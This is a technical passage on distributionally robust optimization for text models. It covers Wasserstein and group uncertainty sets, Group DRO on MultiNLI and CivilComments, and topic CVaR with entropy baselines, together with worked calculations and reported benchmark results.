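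Edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace, is an obvious candidate for measuring the distance between sentences. It puts "the drug is safe" one edit away from "the drug is not safe" and seven edits away from the faithful paraphrase "patients can take this medicine without harm", which shares no words with it. Replacing 10% of such sentences with paraphrases seven edits away requires a radius of 0.7. The same radius also allows 70% of them to be reversed by inserting "not".

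For a classifier, the damage depends on what happens to the label. Many methods keep labels fixed during transport, including the one in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025). Consider a training set split evenly between "the drug is safe", labelled "safe", and "the drug is not safe", labelled "unsafe". At radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can turn a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples into the opposite sentence while they keep their old labels. If a model gives probability $a\ge\tfrac12$ to the correct label of each sentence, its worst-case loss under these moves is

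$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log a-\varepsilon\log(1-a).$$

For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, this is smallest at $a=1-\varepsilon$. A radius of 0.2 therefore limits the model's confidence to 0.8, and at 0.5 the best model gives both labels probability 1/2 and ignores the word "not". Admitting the paraphrases takes a radius of 0.7, which is well above 0.5. This is the same problem as the flipped labels earlier, except that here the adversary creates the wrong labels from a clean training set.

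Letting the adversary change labels doesn't stop it from producing mislabelled examples. Kuhn and colleagues' tutorial adds a separate term to the distance for changing a label, so inserting "not" and correcting the label moves an example farther than inserting "not" alone. The adversary has no reason to move farther to reach a correctly labelled example on which the model does well.

In language modelling, the problem is nonsense text rather than wrong labels, since there are no labels and a good model should give reasonable probability to "the drug is not safe". Replacing a word with one to which the model gives probability $10^{-9}$ produces a loss of about 20.7 at that position alone, so the adversary uses its edits to create strings of improbable words. With an f-divergence ball, garbled text could dominate the worst case only if the corpus already contained some. A Wasserstein ball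 based on edit distance lets the adversary add as much of it as the budget permits, and a model can raise the probability of such strings only by lowering that of real sentences.

### Distance between embeddings

A more promising ground cost compares meanings instead of spellings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of vector similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

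Negation is a problem for this measure too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about Fulbright grants that differ only in "may be available" and "may very well be available". Under SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, their similarity was 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. For vectors of length 1, these values correspond to distances of 0.28 and 0.20, so the sentences with opposite meanings are closer together than the near-paraphrases. This is a single example, but *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports similar behavior in a different embedding model. Among the sentence pairs it compares, a reference answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity, behind the reference answer and a language model's conclusion.

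*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Seven of the eight task types in MTEB, a standard embedding benchmark, use similarity between embeddings, so a model can score well while placing opposite statements close together.

Embeddings may still record negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed images and captions in one space. Adding "not" to a caption moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in broadly the same direction for different concepts (average cosine 0.62). Ranking images by this direction alone separated those with and without the concept moderately well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The result comes from short captions, not general text, but it suggests that ordinary cosine similarity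 gives too little weight to a difference that the embeddings record.

A developer could then change the ground cost so that movement in such a direction is expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do something of this kind for linear models. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in the input and $w_0$ for the weights of an existing model that they trust, they use the cost

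$$\|\Delta\|^2+\lambda_0\,h\big(|w_0^\top\Delta|\big),$$

and forbid label changes. The function $h$ grows with the change in the trusted model's prediction. As $\lambda_0$ grows the ball gets smaller, and at infinity it excludes every move that alters that prediction. Their motive was that ordinary Wasserstein balls are too conservative and shrink a model's weights towards zero, and in their simulations the new cost improved learning from small samples.

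A version for text would need a trusted way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Penalising one negation direction would help with the drug example, but changing "five milligrams" to "fifty milligrams" or swapping the names of two people changes the meaning without any negation. A developer with a reliable way to detect all such changes could also use it to label new examples directly, and would have much less need for the ball.

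Almost every point in an embedding space also corresponds to no text, because any ball of vectors contains infinitely many more points than there are finite strings. A decoder can turn a vector back into a sentence, but the embedding of that sentence may lie somewhere else. One could restrict the adversary to the embeddings of real sentences, but this makes the search much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million variants with one replaced word and about 475 billion with two. Gradient methods avoid this search by moving freely through the space, so they may train the model against inputs that it can never receive.

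Gao's exact link to regularisation, which equates the type-1 worst case with the slope penalty, assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily far apart and that the loss reaches its steepest slope at infinity. Sentences of limited length have embeddings in a bounded region, so for text the penalty is in general only an upper bound and can overstate the worst case.

Finally, the uncertainty set depends on the embedding model used to measure distance. A radius of 0.25 may cover different sentences in one model's space than in another's, so replacing the embedding model can change the set even at the same radius. If the embeddings come from the model being trained, the set also changes during training. For instance, doubling every vector halves the relative size of a perturbation of fixed length, so training can weaken the adversary by scaling up the embeddings without making the model more robust.

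### The rate at which the ball can shrink

The dimension of the embedding raises a statistical question as well. The classical way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the distribution that produced the sample with confidence $1-\beta$. For vectors of dimension $d>2$ and large enough samples, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn get

$$\varepsilon_n(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d},$$

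with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depend on the dimension and on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. The radius therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. At $d=768$, a common size for text embeddings, a billion times as much data multiplies it by

$$(10^9)^{-1/768}=e^{-20.72/768}\approx0.973,$$

a reduction of under 3%. Halving it would take $2^{768}$, or about $10^{231}$, times as much data. A cleverer analysis can't remove this rate, which Kuhn and colleagues' tutorial describes as essentially optimal for the task of covering the true distribution.

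The figure overstates the difficulty if the embeddings lie in a low-dimensional region of the space, because the rate depends on the dimension of that region, not on the number of coordinates in each embedding. If sentence embeddings lay on a 20-dimensional surface, a billionfold increase in data would cut the radius by about 65%, though halving it would still take a million times as much data.

More importantly, a guarantee can be useful even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. The worst-case loss over the ball only has to exceed the true loss, which can happen when the true distribution is outside. Gao proves under suitable conditions that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for this to hold for all settings of the model's parameters at once, with a leftover error of order $1/n$. For a billion examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.00003. *Exact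 Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the leftover error for general classes of models, and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends such results to arbitrary transport costs and common deep-learning losses. High dimension alone is therefore no longer a good reason to reject Wasserstein balls.

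Guarantees of this kind mostly concern sampling error, however. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* points out that most of them need the radius to vanish as the sample grows, which makes DRO a protection against overfitting and not against a real change in the data. Azizian and colleagues' result is an exception, since it can also cover a shift at test time. *Statistical Properties* itself bounds the robust model's excess loss on a shifted test distribution by a sum of three terms:

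$$L\cdot\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}D_c(q,q^{\text{test}})\;+\;C(\varepsilon)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on }\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is the ball around the training distribution and $L$ is a limit on the slope of the loss. A larger radius brings the ball closer to the test distribution but increases the penalty $C(\varepsilon)$. The statistical error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when the space of inputs is bounded, whatever its dimension.

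The ground cost determines both the distance and the slope in this bound. Under edit distance, a test set of paraphrases is far from the training data, while a test set of sentences with reversed meanings and unchanged labels is close. A moderate radius therefore protects better against these reversals, which nobody expects, than against paraphrasing, which was the reason for using DRO.

### What text researchers use instead

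Most practical methods for text replace the ball over whole sentences with a narrower set of changes. The simplest adds a small vector to the embeddings of the input words, chosen to raise the loss most, and trains on the result. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used this method to raise the score of BERT-base, an early language model, on the GLUE collection of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Because these gains are on ordinary test sets, they support embedding perturbation as a regulariser but provide little evidence of robustness to new wording.

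The link between such perturbations and a Wasserstein ball can be loose. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tests a theory about Wasserstein shifts on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The test adds the same vector to each of a sentence's 768-dimensional word embeddings and adjusts the vector's length until the average embedding has moved by the desired radius. The paper calls this method a practical proxy because the method does not enforce the Wasserstein constraint on the full distribution of embeddings. It therefore does not treat the measured slope as a strict test of the theory.

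Synonym sets stay closer to real language. The developer lists acceptable substitutes for each word and requires the model to be right under every combination of them. The equivalent transport problem has a ground cost of zero for texts that the list can produce and infinity for all others. The radius then has no effect, and the dual becomes the average over training examples of the worst loss among each example's permitted variants. If ten words in a sentence have five substitutes each, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, variants. Certified methods avoid checking each one by computing upper and lower bounds on every intermediate value in the network, and use these to bound the loss of any variant from above.

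Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained film-review classifiers this way in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Under the worst substitutions that a search could find, their models were 75% accurate, compared with 35% for models trained on extra examples with random substitutions and 8% for ordinary ones. The set excludes inserting "not", so it excludes the reversal in the drug example. It also excludes the seven-edit paraphrase and every other change in sentence structure. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the substitution list. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so an automatic list can offer "unsafe" as a substitute for "safe". Generating the adversary's text with a model is another way to keep the worst case plausible.

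*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids distances between sentences by using a type-1 Wasserstein ball around a distribution of reward margins. The method trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The model assigns each answer an implicit reward, and the margin $\xi$ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\xi})$. Each margin is a single number, so the dimension is 1 and the ground cost is just the difference between two margins. Other methods put Wasserstein balls on the preference pairs themselves.

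This simplicity has a cost. The slope of the loss is never steeper than 1 and approaches 1 for very negative margins, so when margins can take any value, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-\xi_i}\big)+\varepsilon.$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so DRO has the same solution as ordinary training. Chu and colleagues state this result themselves. Their algorithm restricts the margins to an interval, approximates the loss with six straight lines and finds the worst distribution for each group of 100 pairs. It then uses these distributions to adjust the training loss.

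Training began with 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and the model then ranked its own answers to further prompts in three rounds. The robustly trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, won 24.4% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length. An earlier self-ranking method without the Wasserstein step reached 15.4%, and training on the 2,000 pairs alone reached 9.0%. On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, the robust model scored 6.68 out of 10, slightly below both alternatives.

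Only part of the gain can come from the ball, because Chu and colleagues' procedure already had a win rate of 19.8% with a radius of zero. The best radius they tried was 0.01, and a radius of 0.05 gave 23.2%. Using seven lines instead of six should approximate the worst case more closely, but it lowered the result from 23.2% to 19.1%, less than with no ball. They suspect instability in the solver. When they reversed a quarter of the initial labels, Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while LLaMA-3-8B's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They interpret the rise as a regularising effect of noise, but a ten-point improvement from wrong labels also suggests that the results vary too much between runs to attribute a gain of a few points to the radius.

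Even a clear gain would not show that the model is protected against new wording. Moving a margin changes how strongly the model favours one existing answer over another, but adds no sentences to the training data. Chu and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to noisy preferences and mild shifts, and exclude adversarial prompts.

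## Group sets and the labels they require

Most of the absurd worst cases disappear if the adversary must treat whole groups of texts alike. Hu and colleagues did this in their newsgroup experiment, where they also used an f-divergence to limit how far the groups' proportions could move. Group DRO drops that limit. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions of $m$ groups, its uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

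$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g\;:\;q_g\ge0,\;\sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The adversary can reach that largest loss by putting all the weight on one group, and the worst case is therefore

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb E_q[\ell_\theta]=\max_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell_\theta].$$

Group sets have no radius to choose, but the developer has to label each training text with its group. The model does not need these labels once it is in use.

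In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, 50 are in a dialect and have an average loss of 1, while 60 others are garbled and have a loss of 4. CVaR put all its weight on the garbled comments. If the remaining 890 comments have an average loss of 0.3 and the developer records only whether a comment is in the dialect, the garbled comments are grouped with those 890. This group of 950 has an average loss of 0.53, so the adversary picks the dialect group.

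### The algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the training algorithm that most later work uses. It starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps on small batches of data:

1. Compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell_g)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights react.
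3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters against the weighted gradient: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla\ell_g$.

In the version proven to converge, each update uses a single example from a randomly chosen group. The table shows two updates on three groups with $\eta_q=1$, which is large enough to make the changes visible. The second set of losses is an assumed result of the first gradient step.

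| Group | Starting weight | First loss | Weight after update 1 | Second loss | Weight after update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.3 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.333 | 1.2 | 0.536 | 0.8 | 0.629 |

In the first update the factors are $e^{0.2}=1.22$, $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and $e^{1.2}=3.32$. Their sum is 6.19, so group C's weight is $3.32/6.19=0.536$. Its weight rises again in the second update, although its loss has fallen, because that loss is still the highest of the three. After any number of steps, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of its past losses, so with a small step size one unusual batch changes little. The algorithm of Oren and colleagues instead picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues takes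 less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Negation words in MultiNLI

The best-known experiment on text uses MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used negation words, so a model can do well on average by treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues divided the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gives six groups. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs (0.7%), contains the pairs in which the second sentence has one of these words and follows from the first.

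The BERT model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 82.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy to 81.4%. A simpler method, sampling equally often from all six groups, did worse than ERM on both measures, with an average accuracy of 81.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%.

Equal sampling fixes one mixture in advance, and Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others that were harder to learn. For convex losses, ordinary training on some fixed mixture can always yield the robust model, but for neural networks there may be no such mixture. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss, in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

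The gain from Group DRO also depended on how long training lasted. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, training pairs | Worst-group accuracy, test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, both models classify almost every training pair in every group correctly. Reweighting then has almost no effect, for the same reason as with CVaR on a perfectly fitted training set. The remaining difference between groups is in how well the model generalizes from each group's training pairs to new ones. A model trained for only 3 epochs cannot fit every pair, so there is a trade-off between groups, and Group DRO favours the worst one.

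In the image experiments, a strong penalty on large parameters worked as well as stopping early. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of this penalty and none helped; only short training did. Language modelling is less prone to the problem because a model that fits one kind of text better usually fits another worse.

### Which texts come with groups

A search for four words is enough to produce the MultiNLI groups, but most attributes need human readers. In CivilComments, crowdworkers recorded whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, point out that someone has to check every training comment for every identity, which is expensive. Few public text datasets have such labels, and researchers often reuse the same ones. *Optimal Transport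 Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses four benchmarks, and the only text benchmark is CivilComments with these eight identities.

The CivilComments labels describe what a comment is about, not who wrote it. Training on them can protect comments that mention Muslims, but it gives no assurance about comments that Muslims write. To protect those, the developer would need to know each writer's religion, which web text seldom reveals. Asking writers is slow, and guessing creates a sensitive record about people who never agreed to it. The European Union's data protection law forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Grouping texts by topic or source avoids personal data but protects different subpopulations.

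Even when every example is fully labeled, crossing attributes can produce groups with too few examples. With $L$ output labels and $k$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $L\cdot2^k$ groups. The eight identities and the toxicity label would give 512 groups for about 269,000 training comments, an average of 525 each. Since people mention some identities far more often than others, many combinations would have a handful of comments or none.

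Koh and colleagues avoid the crossing by scoring 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity. Group DRO needs groups that do not overlap, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. An adversary restricted to these four groups cannot raise the share of comments about Muslims without also raising the share about Christians. Some papers, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), also test on the four groups, and their accuracies are not comparable with those on the 16.

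Small groups are also easy to memorise. The smallest group in Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs had 56 images. Under Group DRO with the strong penalty, its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The training loss therefore understates how badly the model does on such a group, so the adversary gives the group too little weight. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples before comparing groups. With $C=2$, the best value in this case, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 5,600 an extra 0.03. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on the photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%. Sagawa and colleagues did not try it on MultiNLI.

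### Labels from a classifier

A developer who cannot label the group of every training example can label a sample. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), accuracy on the minority group rose as the labelled share of the training data grew. The developer can also train a classifier on the labelled examples and use it to label the rest. SSA, one of the methods compared in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), obtains its groups this way. Similarly, a dialect classifier can group texts by dialect without anyone having to ask the writers who they are.

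Such a classifier's mistakes shrink the uncertainty set. Suppose 5% of comments are in a dialect and the classifier flags 90% of these, along with 5% of all other comments. It flags 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25% of the corpus, and only 49% of the flagged comments are in the dialect. If the errors are random, no mixture of the two recorded groups contains more than 49% dialect, so a test set written entirely in the dialect is outside the uncertainty set. With a loss of 1.0 on the dialect and 0.3 elsewhere, the worst-case loss over the uncertainty set is 0.64. Real errors would probably do more harm than random ones, because the classifier is likely to miss writers whose dialect shows only occasionally, leaving their comments in the majority group.

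Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse a simpler relative of Group DRO, which gives all groups equal total weight and retrains only the last layer of a network. They assume two classes and one binary attribute. Two of the four groups are minorities, each with a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and the attribute label is wrong with probability $p$. Each minority's recorded share is then

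$$(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\,\big(\tfrac12-\pi_0\big).$$

For $\pi_0=2\%$ and $p=10\%$, the recorded minority share is 1.8% + 4.8% = 6.6%, so 73% of the recorded minority belongs elsewhere. Balancing should give each true minority a quarter of the total weight, but by their formula each gets 6.9%. As $p$ approaches one half, worst-group accuracy falls to that of ERM. The proof assumes unlimited data, a squared loss and symmetric distributions, so the exact figures may not hold for Group DRO on text. The calculation of the recorded share still applies, and mislabeled examples make up a larger share of a recorded group when the true group is rare. Hand labels can also be wrong. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study of image labels in which annotators were wrong up to 40% of the time.

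A wrong attribute does less harm when it is a close proxy for the right one. On photographs of faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

### Rules written by a language model

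A language model can also propose the groups. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a model batches of training texts without their labels and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For CivilComments, this produced 1,695 candidate rules. They remove faulty and duplicate rules, then keep those associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data. Next, they have a language model edit texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. For instance, removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 43 points.

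Ten rules passed the statistical tests. The six that contained identity terms together recovered six of the eight official identities, all except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava crossed the rules with the toxicity label, drew equal numbers from the resulting groups and retrained the last layer of BERT, a procedure called deep feature reweighting. Worst-group accuracy on the 16 official groups was 71.8%, up from 59.0% under ERM, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They compare the 71.8% with a figure from earlier work, 70.1% for the same procedure with hand-made labels. That comparison figure is unreliable, since *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the hand-labelled procedure at 81.8% on CivilComments. Differences in how papers define the groups may explain the gap.

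Comparisons within the study are safer. The language model's unchecked rules gave 65.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. Their gain was less than half that of the full procedure. The ten single words most strongly tied to toxicity gave 64.8%. All ten were insults, and none named an identity. Adding one rule that had failed the strictest editing test lowered BERT's score by 1.2 points, but this is within the variation between runs, and RoBERTa showed no consistent effect.

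The editing test shows that the classifier relies on a pattern, but not whether it should. The rule with the largest effect detected words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often good evidence that a comment is toxic. A person still has to decide which rules describe a shortcut and which describe the task. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that rules over words miss differences of style and topic. Such rules are therefore poorly suited to a dialect that shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of the corpus.

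### Groups inferred from errors

Just Train Twice needs no group labels on the training data. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary model for a short time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model with those examples repeated several times. The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut first and so gets examples wrong where the shortcut fails. The method selects these examples only once, whereas CVaR looks for the highest losses again at every step. Tuning the method still requires a validation set with group labels.

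| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 82.0% | 68.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues mention that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments, so Just Train Twice's good result there is little evidence that it can find groups. On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice closes about half the gap between ERM and Group DRO and loses almost four points of average accuracy.

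The errors are crude group labels. ERM's worst group on MultiNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error list, so nearly 98% of the repeated examples come from other groups. The list helps mainly because it underrepresents contradictions with a negation word, the pairs from which the model learns the shortcut. They appear in it at a fifth of their usual rate. The list also includes mislabelled examples, and in a toy example in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), Just Train Twice mainly upweighted the mislabelled points.

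Later methods of this family have not closed the gap on MultiNLI. In a 2025 comparison, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 73.4% for AFR, which weights examples by the first model's loss, and 71.2% for BAM. Ravuru and Srivastava found that Just Train Twice lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, from 80.1% to 75.4%. They left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong, too few for the upweighting to work. The first model's errors become less useful for identifying groups as its accuracy rises, unless the developer deliberately keeps it weak.

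### RobustDebias

Known labels can also be combined with learned groups. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) fine-tunes BERT and three related models to fill in missing words in sentences from HolisticBias, a dataset that inserts 594 descriptive terms into templates. The terms are organized by demographic category, so every sentence has a known bias type. The smallest version of the training data has 157,076 sentences about gender, race or religion. An autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct the model's internal representation of a sentence, sorts the sentences into groups. RobustDebias weights reconstruction errors more heavily for rarer bias types, then trains on the largest losses within each group.

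The main test measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one, so 50% is ideal. BERT scored 59.2% after ERM and 59.8% after Group DRO with the three bias types as groups. Using only the largest losses within those groups lowered the score to 55.7%. Autoencoder groups formed without the bias types gave 53.3%, and RobustDebias gave 52.3%. On RoBERTa, however, Group DRO lowered the score from 65.1% to 58.6%, while autoencoder groups and RobustDebias reached 55.2% and 54.9%.

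Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on the bias types. They mattered somewhat more on RoBERTa when three larger categories were added to the training data, which made gender, race and religion minorities. The score was then 56.8% without the bias types and 54.9% with them. Gandhi and colleagues say in one place that their figures come from a single fine-tuned model and in another that they are averages over five runs. They report no spread, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence. They present the method as independent of word lists, but its bias types come from the list of terms behind HolisticBias. A developer with ordinary text would first have to obtain those labels in one of the ways above.

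## Topics and data sources as groups, with a baseline for difficulty

Corpora for language models rarely come with group labels like those in CivilComments. A developer can divide them by source, which is usually recorded, or by topic, which a clustering algorithm can find without human labels. Either way, some kinds of text are harder to predict than others no matter how well a model has learned them. To correct for this, Oren and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss in 2019, and later work on the composition of training data adopted the idea.

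### From sentences to topics

Their toy example is a corpus with six possible sentences, A to F, two from reviews and four from news. Reviews make up 10% of the training text. Sentence F is ungrammatical and extremely rare. The test text may be all reviews, all news or any mixture of the two.

ERM reproduces the training frequencies, so the model gives the two review sentences a combined probability of about 0.1 and does badly on a test set of reviews. CVaR over single sentences, at a low enough $\alpha$, overcorrects. The adversary always picks the sentences with the lowest probability, so the model minimizes the worst-case loss by making all six equally likely, which gives even the ungrammatical sentence a probability of 1/6.

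Topic CVaR lets the adversary change only how common each topic is. If $p(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training text, the adversary may choose any topic shares $q$ with

$$\alpha\,q(z)\le p(z)\quad\text{for every topic }z.$$

Within a topic, all sentences keep their relative frequencies, so F stays rare whatever the adversary does. The set is also far smaller. With ten topics of equal size and $\alpha=0.2$, the most extreme choices are the 45 pairs of topics, whereas a corpus of 1,000 sentences has more than $10^{215}$ subsets of 200. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest topic's share, the limit has no effect, so the set is the same as in Group DRO.

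### Subtracting the difficulty

Restricting the adversary to topics is not enough if it still maximizes log loss. The entropy $H_z$ of a topic, which is the average of $-\log p(x|z)$ over its sentences, is the lowest average loss any model can have on that topic. Long news sentences about many different events have higher entropy than short reviews full of stock phrases.

Suppose a model has learned both kinds of text perfectly and only has to decide how to divide its probability, giving a share $r$ to reviews and $1-r$ to news. If no sentence belongs to both topics, its average loss is $H_{\text{reviews}}-\log r$ on reviews and $H_{\text{news}}-\log(1-r)$ on news. When the adversary may pick either topic, the best $r$ makes these two losses equal:

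$$\frac{r}{1-r}=e^{\,H_{\text{reviews}}-H_{\text{news}}}.$$

With two equally likely review sentences and four equally likely news sentences, $r$ is 1/3. Real sentences differ by much more. If news sentences have 20 nats more entropy on average, which five extra words could account for, $r$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so a method meant to protect reviews gives them almost no weight. The model's loss on reviews is then 20 nats above the minimum, compared with 2.3 nats for ERM with 10% reviews. Oren and colleagues found that, in practice, training with the ordinary log loss also concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

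They therefore measure each sentence against the best possible model of its topic. Their baselined loss is $\log p(x|z)-\log p_\theta(x)$, and its average over a topic is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot|z)}\big[\log p(x|z)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

This is the topic's average log loss minus its entropy. Training then minimises the worst weighted average of these divergences:

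$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_z q(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

In the example above, the two losses become $-\log r$ and $-\log(1-r)$, which are equal at $r=1/2$ whatever the entropies. Subtracting a baseline makes no difference to ERM, because the total subtracted does not depend on the model. In DRO, the amount subtracted differs from topic to topic, so it changes which topic is the worst.

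Nobody knows $p(x|z)$ for real text, but the method needs only its entropy for each topic. Oren and colleagues estimated this with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The bigram model overestimates the entropy, which is harmless if the error is the same for every topic. If it fits one topic worse than the others, that topic's baseline is too high and the adversary gives the topic too little weight.

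Entropy is one of several reasons for a high loss. *DomainPilot* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, lists four reasons that the loss on a single example cannot distinguish: novelty, noise, the difficulty of the domain and the instability of losses on short texts. A baseline for each topic corrects only for the difficulty of the domain.

### Yelp reviews among newswire

To find topics, Oren and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method for inferring topics from words that tend to occur together. LDA assigns each word to a topic, and they placed each sentence in the topic with the largest total probability over its words. They chose ten topics because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

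Training keeps a running average of each topic's baselined loss. It repeatedly ranks the topics from worst to best, gives each a weight $q(z)$ of $p(z)/\alpha$ until the weights add up to 1, and then updates the model, multiplying the gradient for each sentence by $q(z)/p(z)$. For example, if three topics have shares $p(z)$ of 20%, 70% and 10%, average baselined losses of 40, 30 and 60, and $\alpha=0.2$, the third topic gets a weight of 0.5, the first gets the remaining 0.5 and the second gets nothing. Sentences in the third topic therefore count five times as much as usual, and those in the first count 2.5 times as much.

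Low values of $\alpha$ made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never set $\alpha$ below 0.2, gave every topic a multiplier of at least 0.1, and weighted recent losses more heavily in the running average.

Their main experiment kept the Yelp sentences fixed and varied the amount of newswire. At 10% Yelp, with 4.5 million newswire sentences, ERM's perplexity on reviews rose from 32 to 43. Topic CVaR lowered it by 5.5 points, half of the rise, and did about as well as a version that was told which corpus each sentence came from. Stopping ERM early, at its best point on Yelp validation text, helped little. At 70% Yelp, the newswire slightly improved ERM's predictions, and it made them much worse only below 40%.

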